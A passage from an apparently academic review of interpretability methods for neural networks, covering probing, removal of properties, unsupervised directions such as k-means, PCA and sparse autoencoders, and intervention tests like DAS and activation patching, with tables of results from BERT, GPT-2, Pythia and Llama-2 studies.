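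### Carrying information and using it

Harding proposes three conditions for saying that a network's activations represent a property:

- **Information:** the activations carry information about the property.
- **Use:** the network uses this information to perform its task.
- **Misrepresentation:** an activation could, at least in principle, represent the property wrongly.

Harding imagines a BERT model trained to judge grammar that rejects the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room". A researcher suggests that BERT took "waltzes" for a verb. This explanation is right only if the activations carry information about parts of speech, the later layers use that information to judge sentences, and in this case the activation led those layers to process the noun "waltzes" as a verb. A probe that finds nouns and verbs in separate clusters supports only the first of these conditions.

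Harding drew the conditions from widely held views in the philosophy of cognitive science and treats them as building blocks for a theory, not a strict definition. The misrepresentation condition is the most disputed. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) calls it redundant for its own purposes but keeps a version of the use condition. *Representation in large language models* (2025) also drops misrepresentation, and argues that a general account of representation should not depend on a particular task. For experiments, however, tying use to a task seems helpful, because a network may use a property for one output but not another.

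Millière and Buckner say that standard probing provides evidence only for the information condition. In their example, someone throws block letters that spell a word into a pond. A person with the right equipment might work out the word from the ripples, but the pond does not represent the word. A clustering method could even sort ripples from different words into groups that match the words perfectly, without using labels, and the pond still would not represent them. Unlike the pond, a network has later layers that take the activations as input, but those layers may not use the pattern the researcher found.

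A structure can also affect a model's output without the model using it. In a network with random weights, changing almost any part of an activation will change the output, but the network does not use the information in that part to perform a task.

Joshi and colleagues divide claims about networks more finely, using the three levels of causal question that the computer scientist Judea Pearl distinguished. Their example is a model that refuses harmful requests:

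1. At the level of association, a researcher asks whether certain activations tend to occur when the model refuses.
2. At the level of intervention, the researcher asks whether changing those activations changes how often it refuses.
3. At the counterfactual level, the researcher asks whether a particular change would have made the model refuse a particular request that it in fact answered.

Evidence at one level does not support a claim at a higher level. Activations may predict refusal only because an earlier layer encodes some other concept that affects both the activations and the refusal. Joshi and colleagues place SAEs and automated feature descriptions at the level of association, because neither good reconstruction nor an accurate description shows that a feature has a causal role. They also cite work in which a linear probe was highly accurate but steering along its direction did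 not reliably change the model's behaviour.

Some researchers are more hopeful about unsupervised methods that come with a mathematical guarantee. The sparse shift autoencoder, for example, learns from pairs of texts that differ in a few unknown concepts. If its assumptions hold, it provably recovers the concepts that vary, although it can't separate concepts that always change together, such as sentiment and topic. This would answer Locatello and colleagues' objection that the data alone don't determine the right directions. But the guarantee covers only which concepts vary between the texts, so a researcher would still have to show that the network uses them.

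A causal claim about what a probe finds need not mean that the model uses it. In *Latent Causal Probing*, Jin and Rinard (2024) study a language model trained on short programs that move a robot around a grid. The training text gives the grid before and after each program but none of the states in between. Jin and Rinard train probes to recover the intermediate states, then compare their accuracy with that of probes trained on states computed from altered rules for the robot's commands. Under certain conditions, higher accuracy for the true rules shows that the model learned something about the intermediate states from its training text. This is a causal finding about how the information got into the activations. Information about the robot's position would help predict the next command, so later layers plausibly use it, but the comparison does not test whether they do.

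### Properties that a task does not require

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested whether networks encode properties that are useless for their task. The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. From a large collection of sentence pairs, they selected about 70,000 in which the main verbs were all in the past tense. Tense can't help a network classify these pairs, because it never varies. They trained one network on this set and another on an equally large random sample of the full collection, then probed both for tense using new sentences. They repeated the experiment for whether a sentence's subject was singular or plural, and again for whether its object was.

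The table shows probe accuracy for a network that reads each sentence in both directions and averages the results. Guessing would score 50 per cent. "Pretrained" means the network started with word vectors learned from other text, and "random" means it started with random vectors.

| Property | Pretrained, property varies (%) | Pretrained, property constant (%) | Random, property varies (%) | Random, property constant (%) |
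|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9 | 82.8 | 63.8 | 63.1 |
| Subject number | 79.5 | 78.8 | 68.5 | 69.1 |
| Object number | 76.1 | 75.5 | 63.9 | 63.8 |

The probes recovered a property almost equally well whether or not it could help with the task. Most of the information about tense evidently came from the pretrained word vectors, and training on the main task did not remove it. The words that carried the property in the test sentences did not appear in the probes' training data, so the probes had not simply memorised words.

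The control is imperfect because the automatic rules Ravichander and colleagues used to sort the sentences agreed with existing tense labels about 89 per cent of the time, so some other tenses probably remained in the past-tense set. A property that a task doesn't require may also still affect the output. Training only on past-tense sentences does not penalise a network for being sensitive to tense, so the network might respond differently to a sentence in the present. The experiment therefore shows that a property can get a high probe score without being necessary for the task, but it does not directly measure whether the network uses that property.

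Ravichander and colleagues avoided the sorting problem by using an artificial version of the task. Each example was a pair of strings made from the letters a, b and c, and the correct answer depended only on whether both strings began with the same letter. They inserted a c at a random place in half the strings, so its presence was irrelevant to the answer. A probe could still detect the c with accuracy well above chance.

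### Removing a property and measuring the loss

In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues measured more directly whether BERT uses the information a probe finds. They trained a linear probe on BERT's last-layer activations, removed the directions it relied on, and repeated this with new probes until no linear probe did noticeably better than always guessing the most common label. They then passed the altered activations to the part of BERT that predicts words. Removing any direction might do some damage, so for comparison they also removed the same number of random directions.

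BERT could see the words it had to predict, so it got about 94 per cent of them right before any removal.

| Property | Most common label (%) | Probe accuracy (%) | Directions removed (of 768) | Word prediction after removal (%) | After removing random directions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 11.4 | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 13.2 | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
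| Part of speech, 12 tags | 31.8 | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of named entity | 86.1 | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 59.3 | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 58.5 | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

The phrase boundaries are the clearest example of information that is present in a layer but hardly necessary for the output. A probe recovers them far more accurately than chance, yet removing them slightly improves word prediction. In contrast, removing the 12 part-of-speech tags lowers word-prediction accuracy by 32 points, while removing random directions lowers it by fewer than five.

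Elazar and colleagues also ran the test with the words hidden, as in BERT's training. Removing phrase starts then lowered accuracy from 57.7 to 56.9 per cent, and removing phrase ends lowered it to 56.2. Removing random directions instead lowered it to 57.5 and 57.3. So BERT may make slight use of phrase boundaries when it can't see the word. Elazar and colleagues suggest that earlier layers may already have used these boundaries. A claim that a network uses or doesn't use a property therefore has to specify the layer and the task.

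The fall in accuracy from 94 to 7 per cent for grammatical relations is much less informative than it looks. Removing 738 of 768 dimensions leaves little of the representation, and removing as many at random lowers accuracy almost as much. With hidden words, accuracy is exactly the same after either kind of removal. The comparison also assumes that the procedure removes the intended property and little else, which is hard to guarantee.

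Elazar and colleagues report that probe accuracy had almost no rank correlation with importance for word prediction (p = 0.871). This is weak evidence, because with only six properties even a fairly strong correlation could fail a significance test. The result also depends on how the probes are compared. When the properties in the same table are ranked by how far the probe beats guessing the most common label, the correlation with the loss in word-prediction accuracy is 0.77. The phrase boundaries support their conclusion better, because one such case is enough to show that a probe can score highly on a property that word prediction doesn't depend on.

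Both this study and that of Ravichander and colleagues used supervised probes, but their lesson also applies to unsupervised methods because it concerns what the activations contain, not how a researcher finds it. If a clustering method had separated past from present tense in the network trained only on past-tense sentences, the clusters would have been no better evidence that the task needs tense. However, unsupervised methods tend to find prominent structure, which the model might be more likely to use.

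### Equal roles, unequal variance

Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, tested whether the features that stand out are the important ones. They trained a small network on lists of 32 zeros and ones to compute two features and give each through a separate output. The easy feature was the value of one entry, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other entries was odd. The network learned to output both with perfect accuracy on new lists, so each feature had the same role once computed.

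Lampinen and colleagues then measured how much of the variance in the last hidden layer each feature explained, by regressing the activations on the feature's value. The easy feature explained over 50 per cent of the variance and the hard feature only about 5 per cent, according to the group's later paper, *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025).

An unsupervised probe would therefore give a misleading picture of this network. When Lampinen and colleagues plotted the activations along the first two principal components, they saw two clusters that matched the easy feature exactly and almost no sign of the hard one. When they kept only those two components, the network's outputs were still perfectly accurate for the easy feature but no better than chance for the hard one, which needed at least four components.

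They also checked that the network used both features. For each feature, they took the average difference in activation between inputs with and without it, and added or subtracted a multiple of this difference. They could reverse the network's answer about either feature on every test input without affecting its answer about the other, except when the change to the hard feature was extremely large. Reversing the hard feature took a smaller change than reversing the easy one, because the network represented it with less variance.

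The imbalance arose partly because networks learn easy features first, and features learned earlier tend to take up more variance. Training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap but did not close it. A hard feature can also be spread across several patterns, because there are more ways to compute it. Features that were rarer in the training data also took up less variance, even when the network output them just as accurately.

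Lampinen and colleagues found similar biases in transformers and image networks, though not always in the same direction. One common type of image network represented shape more strongly than colour, although colour was easier to learn. The experiments used small networks and controlled tasks, and researchers can rarely match the roles of a language model's features so exactly. Still, they show that how much variance a feature explains can depend on details of training that have little to do with how the network uses it.

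Other unsupervised methods have the same weakness. In similarity analysis, two networks that each computed a pair of hard features could look less similar to each other than to a network that computed only easy ones. Lampinen and colleagues also warn that SAEs may neglect low-variance features, because minimising squared error favours high-variance ones. This fits Korznikov and colleagues' finding that SAEs recovered mainly the most common features in artificial data.

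The later paper gives homomorphic encryption as an extreme case, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it. The calculation depends on the data, but the values the computer handles reveal almost nothing about the data to anyone without the key. No trained network is known to work this way, but the example shows that information can be essential to a computation without forming visible clusters or directions.

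### Prominence as a guide to what to test

The best defence of unsupervised probes is that training should tend to shrink any large feature that serves no purpose, because a layer has limited room and a feature with large variance can interfere with the others. Whatever remains prominent is therefore probably useful.

Some evidence supports this. On Ravichander and colleagues' artificial task, smaller versions of the network encoded less about the irrelevant letter. Lampinen and colleagues cite a 2024 study of image recognition in which simpler features also tended to matter more to the network's decisions. They also trained new classifiers on their own networks' activations, using labels that the easy and hard features predicted equally well. When both features were highly predictive, the classifiers relied more on the easy one. Later layers may well do the same, since they also learn from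 the activations of earlier layers.

The argument is also stronger for language models than for networks trained on one narrow task. A model that predicts all kinds of text can use almost any regular property of text for some prediction. Tense was useless for the past-tense sentence pairs, but a model needs it to choose the right verb forms when continuing a story.

However, keeping unused structure may do too little harm to matter. On the artificial task, accuracy was the same at every network size, so encoding the irrelevant letter did not measurably hurt the larger networks. Extra variance also does not always improve accuracy. In Lampinen and colleagues' network, the variance of the easy feature kept growing long after the network had learned to output it, especially while performance on the hard feature was improving fastest.

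Even if a prominent feature is useful for something, it may not affect the output a researcher cares about. Topic probably helps a language model predict the next word of a news article, but it may have no bearing on whether the model refuses a request. Prominence is a reasonable guide to which features to test first, but it can't replace the test, and less prominent features need testing too. In Lampinen and colleagues' network, testing only the first two principal components would have correctly shown that the easy feature affects the output, but would have missed the hard feature.

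## Testing discovered structure by intervention

Researchers test whether a cluster, component or feature affects a network's output by turning it into a direction, changing activations along that direction and measuring how the output changes. Directions found without labels often have an effect, though usually a smaller one than directions fitted with labels. Directions trained on the network's output have the largest effects, but this training can produce effects even in a network that has learned nothing.

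### Turning a finding into a change

Each kind of finding gives a vector. For two clusters, it is the difference between their centres; for PCA, the component itself; and for an SAE feature, the feature's decoder direction. Dividing the vector by its length gives a unit vector *a*. Several related directions span a subspace, and the researcher can change them all together.

The researcher can then delete, replace or add to the part of an activation along a. For replacement, the model processes a base text with activation b and a source text with activation s, and the two texts differ in the property of interest. The base run then continues with

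b + [(s − b) · a] a

The new activation matches the source along *a* and matches the base in every direction perpendicular to *a*. If *a* captures the property and the network uses it, the output for the base text should shift towards the output for the source text.

Researchers usually compare the result with a swap along a random direction, but this is a weak control. In 768 dimensions, a random direction typically captures less than 4 per cent of the length of s − b (the expected share is about 1/√768), while a direction between two cluster centres may capture more than half. The random swap therefore has little effect partly because it hardly changes the activation. A fairer control adds a random vector as long as the change being tested. Swapping along another principal component with similar variance is a stricter test, since later layers may respond more to directions along which activations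 normally vary.

The researcher also needs to measure outputs that should stay the same, because a change that damages every prediction will also damage the one under study.

A test also has to be hard enough for some candidates to fail. Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*, studied Mamba, a language model that updates a running state instead of using attention. They selected the parts of its activations with the highest variance and checked whether setting them to zero hurt next-word prediction. This left 668 of 768 candidates, which they multiplied by two or five. Across seven models and six benchmarks, this scaling improved performance by 8.27 per cent on average. The scaling evidently has an effect, but a filter that keeps 87 per cent of the candidates does little to explain it. Scaling all 768 would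 show whether the selection mattered.

### Sentiment directions with and without labels

Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, compared five ways of finding a sentiment direction. They collected activations at the adjective in short film reviews built from a template, such as "I thought this movie was incredible, I enjoyed it". Two-cluster k-means and the first principal component used no labels. Logistic regression and the mean difference (the average positive activation minus the average negative one) used labels. Distributed alignment search (DAS) used both labels and the model's output, because it trains a direction so that swapping activations along it changes the output as intended.

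The five directions were similar. In the first layer of GPT-2 small, the cosine similarity was 0.95 between the principal component and the mean difference, and 0.79 between the k-means and logistic regression directions. None of the five had a cosine similarity above 0.03 with a random direction.

Tigges and colleagues then swapped activations along each direction in Pythia-1.4b, a larger open model, and counted how often the model's preferred answer reversed. The template reviews used adjectives that were not in the fitting data. The real reviews were phrases from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank that the model classified correctly. The table gives each method's result at its best layer.

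| Direction | Template reviews reversed (%) | Real reviews reversed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| K-means | 72.7 | 14.8 |
| First principal component | 72.7 | 12.3 |
| Mean difference | 81.8 | 17.4 |
| Logistic regression | 86.4 | 16.8 |
| DAS | 100 | 53.5 |
| Random | 0 | 0.6 |

Labels alone made only a modest difference, especially on real reviews. The large gap was between DAS, which trained on the output, and the other methods. But the template helped k-means and PCA considerably. Both look for the largest variation, and sentiment was almost the only thing that varied between the adjectives, so they were likely to find it.

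Tigges and colleagues also added larger and larger negative multiples of the sentiment direction to a glowing review, which made the model's continuation steadily more negative but still coherent. When they deleted the direction on real reviews, the model lost 76 per cent of its above-chance accuracy. Deleting it only at commas removed 36 per cent, so the model evidently gathers sentiment at punctuation marks as well as storing it on emotional words. Intervening only at the adjectives would therefore have underestimated the direction's role.

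### CausalGym

A broader comparison gives a less favourable picture of unsupervised directions. Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024), in *CausalGym*, tested seven methods on 29 grammatical tasks and nine Pythia models, with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. One task uses pairs such as "The author near the senators" and "The authors near the senators", which call for "is" and "are". The researchers fitted each direction on 400 examples and swapped along it on 100 others. For a base text that calls for "is", the effect is

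log [ p(is)/p(are) × p′(are)/p′(is) ]

where p is the probability before the swap and p′ the probability after it. A swap that does nothing scores zero. In each layer they kept the position in the sentence with the largest average effect, then averaged over layers and tasks.

They also adapted the control tasks of Hewitt and Liang. In the control, the swap has to make the model choose between two unrelated words, "dog" and "give", instead of "is" and "are", while the sentences and their division into two groups stay the same. Selectivity here is the effect on the real words minus the effect on the control words. The table gives the results for the one-billion-parameter model.

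| Direction | Effect | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|
| DAS | 10.74 | 3.34 |
| Linear probe | 3.66 | 4.24 |
| Mean difference | 3.17 | 3.09 |
| K-means | 2.13 | 1.85 |
| First principal component | 2.07 | 1.78 |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 0.29 | 0.36 |
| Random | 0.03 | 0.04 |

With natural logarithms, an effect of 2.13 multiplies the odds of the other word by about eight, and an effect of 3.66 by about 39. The unsupervised directions therefore have real effects, but much weaker ones than the probe's. Across the nine models, k-means achieved between 38 and 59 per cent of the probe's effect. The sentences in these tasks vary in their nouns and verbs as well as in grammar, so on some tasks the unsupervised methods probably found a different distinction, though how often can't be determined from an average.

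Labels don't guarantee a strong effect either, since linear discriminant analysis uses them but hardly does better than a random direction. It finds the direction that best separates the groups after adjusting for other variation. As Schouten and Bloem pointed out for truth, this need not be the direction in which an activation must move to produce a strong effect. The method also estimates the other variation from only 400 examples.

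Subtracting the control removes more than two-thirds of DAS's score, and on the 6.9-billion-parameter model DAS is less selective than the mean difference (2.48 against 2.85). The control affects DAS most because only DAS trains on the words to be produced. The other methods use the same activations and groups in both versions, so they find the same direction. The probe's selectivity exceeds its effect, which means that swapping along its direction sometimes moved the control words the wrong way.

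Arora and colleagues also found that the right word to intervene on changes from layer to layer. In "No athlete that loved the ministers has landed", the word "No" makes "any" a possible next word. In the one-billion-parameter model, this information moves to "that" in an early layer, to "has" in the middle layers and to "landed" in later ones. A direction that has a causal role would appear to have none if it were tested at the wrong word.

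### Truth directions

*The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) used interventions to choose where to look for truth before fitting any probe. Marks and Tegmark gave Llama-2 models a few statements marked TRUE or FALSE, followed by an unmarked false one, "The city of Chicago is in Canada". They then ran the same prompt with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago" and copied activations from this run into the original, one position and layer at a time. Copying activations at the city's name, the end of the statement or the end of the prompt raised the probability of "TRUE". Presumably the activations at the city's name encode the city and those at the end of the prompt encode the answer, so they took their activations from the end of the statement.

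There, the top two principal components clearly separated true from false statements in the two larger models. As with the sentiment template, the data made this easier, because each set of statements varied in little besides truth. The separation could also reflect the text's probability. On statements such as "The city of Paris is in France", truth had a correlation of 0.85 with the probability that Llama-2-70B gave the text. On negated statements, the correlation was −0.63, because the model still gives a high probability to "France" after "The city of Paris is not in". Testing on both kinds of statement therefore shows whether the separation follows truth or probability.

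*The Geometry of Truth* compares logistic regression, the mean difference and CCS, and reports interventions that made models treat false statements as true and true ones as false. The mean difference was about as accurate as the other methods, but the directions it identified had more influence on the output. Probes with similar accuracy can therefore differ in causal effect, so an unsupervised probe that matches a supervised one on accuracy still needs its own intervention test.

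A direction found on one set of statements may also fail to work on another. In Llama-2-13B, the direction from false to true for "x is larger than y" statements was opposite to the one for "x is smaller than y" statements. Moving the representation of a false "smaller" statement along the truth direction for "larger" statements would presumably make it look even more false. In Llama-2-70B, both sets separated into true and false along a common direction.

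### Steering with SAE features

SAEs produce thousands of candidate directions, each with a testable description. If a feature's description is "references to coffee", strengthening it should make the model write about coffee. Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, tested this for ten topics, including coffee, chess and yoga, with 210 open-ended prompts and four models of up to eight billion parameters. They compared SAEs with supervised probes, with steering vectors (mean differences between texts with and without the topic) and with the logit lens, which uses the model's own output matrix to assign a direction to each word. A variant, the tuned lens, adds a trained correction. To make the methods comparable, they measured the size of each change relative to the original activation. They counted a success if the topic word appeared in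 the next 30 tokens, and asked Llama-3.1-8B to rate the text's coherence.

The two lenses generally worked best. While coherence stayed within one point of normal, the logit lens succeeded about half the time and the tuned lens about 60 per cent of the time. SAEs, probes and steering vectors needed much larger changes to succeed reasonably often. The probes were not good directions for steering, even though they had classified every test sentence correctly. Asking the model to write about the topic gave a better combination of success and coherence than any intervention.

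The lenses had an advantage because their directions are defined by the words they make more likely, and the test counted those words. Their success shows little about what the network had represented before the intervention. Bhalla and colleagues attribute the weak SAE results mostly to inaccurate labels. For instance, a feature labelled as references to coffee sometimes turned out to respond to beans. Such a feature may still have had a causal role that its label did not describe.

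For religion, gendered language and French, no method worked consistently across models. SAEs and most other methods often produced heavy repetition or inserted the topic where it made no sense, as in "the piano is actually a Christian Muslim". Bhalla and colleagues report that *AxBench* (2025), a steering benchmark by another group, reached similar conclusions.

Korznikov and colleagues' partly random SAEs did as well as fully trained ones on causal editing, so even successful steering would not show that an SAE had learned the feature through training. A convincing test of SAE features would therefore compare them with directions from a random SAE, selected and labelled by the same procedure.

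### Subspaces with little mutual dependence

A single direction suits a yes-or-no property, but a property like the previous word has thousands of possible values. Huang and Hahn (2025), in *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, divide the whole activation space into orthogonal subspaces, each meant to hold one such property. They assume that the values of a property exclude each other; for example, the previous word cannot be both "the" and "under". If a subspace holds one property, the activations projected onto it lie along a limited number of lines, so each projected activation has a close neighbour. If the subspace mixes two properties, the projections spread over every combination of their values, and neighbours are further apart.

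Their method uses this difference:

1. It rotates the activation space and divides it into small subspaces of equal size.
2. Within each subspace, it finds every activation's nearest neighbour.
3. It adjusts the rotation to bring the neighbours closer, keeping the subspaces at right angles.
4. It estimates the mutual information between subspaces, merges pairs that remain too dependent, and continues until no such pairs are left.

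The fit uses neither labels nor the model's output. Huang and Hahn tested the result on GPT-2 small, using two tasks for which earlier studies had mapped the model's internal workings. In each of five tests, they changed one piece of information in the input, such as the previous word or the last two digits of a year, and patched the subspaces one at a time. If a single subspace holds the information, only patching that subspace should have a large effect. They measured how concentrated the effect was with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all subspaces have the same effect and close to 1 if a single one has nearly all of it. They regard values above 0.6 as satisfactory.

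The table shows averages over their five tests. The last two columns divide each subspace's effect by its number of dimensions or by its variance, so that large subspaces do not dominate just because of their size.

| Partition | Raw effect | Per dimension | Per unit of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-dependence subspaces | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| Clusters of SAE features | 0.68 | 0.42 | 0.59 |
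| Principal components, largest variance in smallest subspace | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.42 |
| Random rotation | 0.35 | 0.13 | 0.14 |

The low-dependence subspaces clearly beat principal components and random rotations. Their lead over clusters of SAE features depends on the adjustment for size. Without it, the two are almost equal, and the SAE clusters do better on two of the five tests. Huang and Hahn report results for the settings of their method that performed best on these tests, so its scores partly reflect that selection.

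Their experiment on Qwen2.5-1.5B has a stronger design because it tests for two effects. The prompt includes the statement that Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in Literature, and later "Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in" for the model to complete. The model can copy "Literature" from the prompt or recall "Physics", and it copied about 60 per cent of the time. To disable recall, they replaced both mentions of Planck with an invented name and patched activations from this altered run into the original. To disable copying, they replaced only the first mention.

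Patching a 256-dimensional subspace of the 1,536-dimensional layer from the run that disabled recall made the model copy every time. Patching the same subspace from the run that disabled copying did not change its answers. Another subspace, of 64 dimensions, affected copying but not recall. Other ways of dividing the space typically gave subspaces that affected both. General damage from patching alone is unlikely to produce this pattern, although the researchers caution that nobody has mapped the full mechanism in this model.

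### Effects through dormant pathways

Swapping activations between inputs along a direction that tracks a property can change the output even if the network never uses that property. Makelov, Lange and Nanda explained how this can happen in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (2023). One direction follows the property but has no effect on later layers. Another, dormant direction would affect the output but does not vary across normal inputs. Swapping along a mixture of the two can produce an effect that neither produces alone.

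Suppose an activation has two numbers. The first is +1 for plural subjects and −1 for singular ones, but later layers don't use it. The output equals the second number, which is always 0 unless an intervention changes it. The base activation is (−1, 0) and the source is (1, 0). Swapping along the first axis gives (1, 0), and swapping along the second leaves (−1, 0), so the output stays at 0 in both cases. The direction halfway between the axes is a = (1, 1)/√2. The difference between source and base is (2, 0), and its dot product with a is √2, so swapping along a adds √2 × a = (1, 1) to the base. The result is (0, 1), which changes the output from 0 to 1.

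The swap has only moved information from a part of the activation that has no effect into a part that is normally inactive, so the result does not show that the network uses the subject's number, even though it appears to. Methods trained to change the output, such as DAS, are prone to finding such mixtures of these two parts.

K-means, PCA and the mean difference cannot give weight to a direction that never varies in the data used for the fit. In this example, the second number is always 0, so the difference between the cluster centres lies along the first axis, and so does the first principal component. This is an advantage of fitting without the output, and it partly makes up for the smaller effects.

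A similar argument applies to Huang and Hahn's subspaces. If one subspace contained the halfway direction and another contained the direction at right angles to it, both would carry the first number and be strongly dependent. Their method is designed to remove that dependence by rotating or merging the subspaces. If it merges them, patching copies both numbers from the source, which gives (1, 0) and no false effect. But real directions are rarely completely silent, and with limited data a method may not separate them exactly.

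### Activations outside their normal range

Intervening along unsupervised directions can still produce activations that no input would. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, give a geometric reason. If a class of activations fills a circle of radius r around the origin, it contains (r, 0) and (0, r). Copying the first coordinate of (r, 0) into (0, r) gives (r, r), which is r√2 from the origin and therefore outside the circle.

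Grant and colleagues also found this kind of divergence in practice. Swaps along a mean difference, SAE reconstructions, and a version of DAS all produced activations that differed from natural ones by more than natural samples differed from each other. They stress that divergence alone does not make the earlier conclusions wrong.

Their worked example shows how it could. A layer with four numbers feeds three hidden units, each of which outputs zero unless its input is positive. The network chooses class A if the units' outputs add up to more than zero. Each class has two natural activations, and the difference between the class means is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). The table shows what happens after adding this vector to the class B activations.

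| Activation | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class A, example 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Class A, example 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Class B, either example | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Class B, example 1, after addition | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Class B, example 2, after addition | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The intervention changes both class B examples to class A, but one of them changes because of unit 3, which is inactive for every natural activation. Someone who looked only at the output would miss this and conclude that the vector had reproduced the network's usual way of recognising class A.

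Grant and colleagues suggest projecting the changed activation back into the region spanned by natural class A activations. This removes the false effect here, but it also removes the effect in the other example, where the network had used an ordinary unit. Both projections land on the midpoint between the two class A activations, which the network does not assign to class A, so an activation that lies between natural ones may not itself be natural.

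Divergence from the usual range of activations does not always matter. Later layers may ignore the part of the activation that diverged, or respond only to whether a number is positive, so an unusual size has no effect. Whether divergence is harmful also depends on the claim being tested. It may undermine a claim about which units carry the effect without undermining the claim that a direction affects the final answer.

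Researchers can also train interventions to stay closer to natural activations. Grant and colleagues added a penalty to DAS that pulls each patched activation towards the average of natural activations with the intended properties. On artificial data, a version trained on this penalty alone reduced a measure of divergence from 0.032 to 0.007, while accuracy stayed above 99 per cent. Directions fitted this way also transferred better to a different set of classes. But the penalty requires labels, because researchers must know which activations have the intended properties.

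### Incomplete and unselective changes

An intervention may also remove only part of a property, and later layers can use what remains, which can hide the property's causal role. If the intervention damages other properties, the target property can appear to have a causal role that it doesn't have.

Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, measured both problems in BERT. The task was choosing a singular or plural verb in sentences such as "The boy with the keys [...] the door". They intervened on the number of the subject ("boy") and checked whether this also changed the number of the nearby noun ("keys"). They measured both properties before and after the intervention, using separate supervised probes trained on other data. Completeness is how closely the probe's output for the subject's number matches the intended new value or, if the intervention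 tries to remove that property, how evenly the probe divides its probability between singular and plural. Selectivity here is how little the other noun's number changes. Reliability is the harmonic mean of the two, so it is high only when both are high.

The table shows last-layer results for four of the six methods. INLP and RLACE are linear removal methods, and INLP is the procedure used in amnesic probing. AlterRep uses the same classifiers as INLP but moves activations to the opposite side of their boundaries. FGSM makes a small change that causes a nonlinear probe to predict the opposite number.

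| Method | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep, replacement | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM, replacement | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| INLP, removal | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE, removal | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

AlterRep had the greatest effect on the output, reversing almost all of BERT's answers. No method was reliable in every layer. Nonlinear replacement worked best in layers 1 to 9 and AlterRep in layers 10 to 12, so a linear direction that works near the output may work poorly in earlier layers.

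The low scores for removal may partly come from the measurement. Changing "boy" to "boys" gives a normal sentence, but no English sentence has a subject that is neither singular nor plural. The checking probes were therefore never trained on activations for such a subject, and their outputs may be unreliable. Canby and colleagues offer this explanation and regard it as a problem with the idea of removal, not just with particular methods.

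Unsupervised findings also need to be tested by intervention. Deleting a single k-means direction may leave copies of the property elsewhere in the representation, so replacing one cluster's value with another's is usually a better first test. If the clusters follow both topic and sentiment, the replacement changes both, but a researcher can repeat the test on pairs of texts that differ in only one of them.

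### When the intervention learns too much

An intervention that learns from examples raises the same doubt that led researchers to unsupervised probes, because one that is too powerful can construct a route to the output from activations that merely contain the input. In Arora and colleagues' control task, DAS made Pythia models choose between "dog" and "give" according to grammatical features that have no natural connection with either word. It could do this by mixing a direction that differs between the two groups of sentences with one that makes "dog" more likely than "give", much like the mixture in the dormant-pathway example. DAS also found effects in a model that had been initialised but not trained.

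DAS did worse on new data when given more dimensions. In the study by Tigges and colleagues, intervening on one dimension reversed 53.5 per cent of the model's answers on real reviews, compared with 49.0 per cent for two dimensions and 39.4 per cent for three. The extra dimensions seem to have fitted details of the template.

DAS can only rotate the activation space before it makes a swap. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) shows that without such a restriction, and under certain assumptions, a sufficiently flexible nonlinear map can make almost any algorithm appear to match almost any network. Suppose an algorithm has a hidden variable that can be 0 or 1, and every input to the network has its own activation. The map can then act as a table that assigns each activation the value the algorithm would compute for that input. To change the variable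 from 0 to 1, the map looks up an activation that makes the network give the answer the algorithm would give after the change. Every swap works as predicted because the map itself performs the algorithm.

The remedies resemble those for supervised probes. Researchers can restrict the intervention to a few linear dimensions, run it with arbitrary outputs and on an untrained network, and test it on new kinds of input. They can also fix the direction before looking at the output. K-means, PCA and SAEs do this automatically, which leaves much less room to fit the intervention to the output. Some room remains if researchers choose the layer, position, feature or strength by its effect, so they should then confirm the effect on new texts.

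### How far a passed test extends

If swapping along a k-means direction at a particular layer and particular words reverses most of a model's answers on template reviews, this is evidence that the model's judgement of such reviews depends on something along that direction at that layer and those words. It does not show that sentiment is the only thing there, or that the direction has the same role elsewhere. On real reviews, the same method rarely reversed the answer.

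The same limit applies when researchers replace a larger part of a representation. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, trained small transformers on tasks such as matching nested brackets. They then simplified the models' internal representations by replacing them with cluster centres or keeping only the leading components. The simplified models behaved much like the originals on inputs similar to the training data. They matched the originals less well on new kinds of input, such as brackets nested more deeply than any in training, because the discarded details mattered more there.

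An intervention can also have an effect that appears only in some contexts. Grant and colleagues added a number representing context to their small network. The same patched activation gave class A when this number was below 0.75 and a third class, C, when it was above. With natural activations, a context number below 1 could not have made the network choose C. A researcher who tested only low values would have seen the intended change and missed the side effect. Testing a few contexts that differ sharply from the fitting data is more informative than testing many more examples similar to that data.

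## Searches guided by the effect on the output

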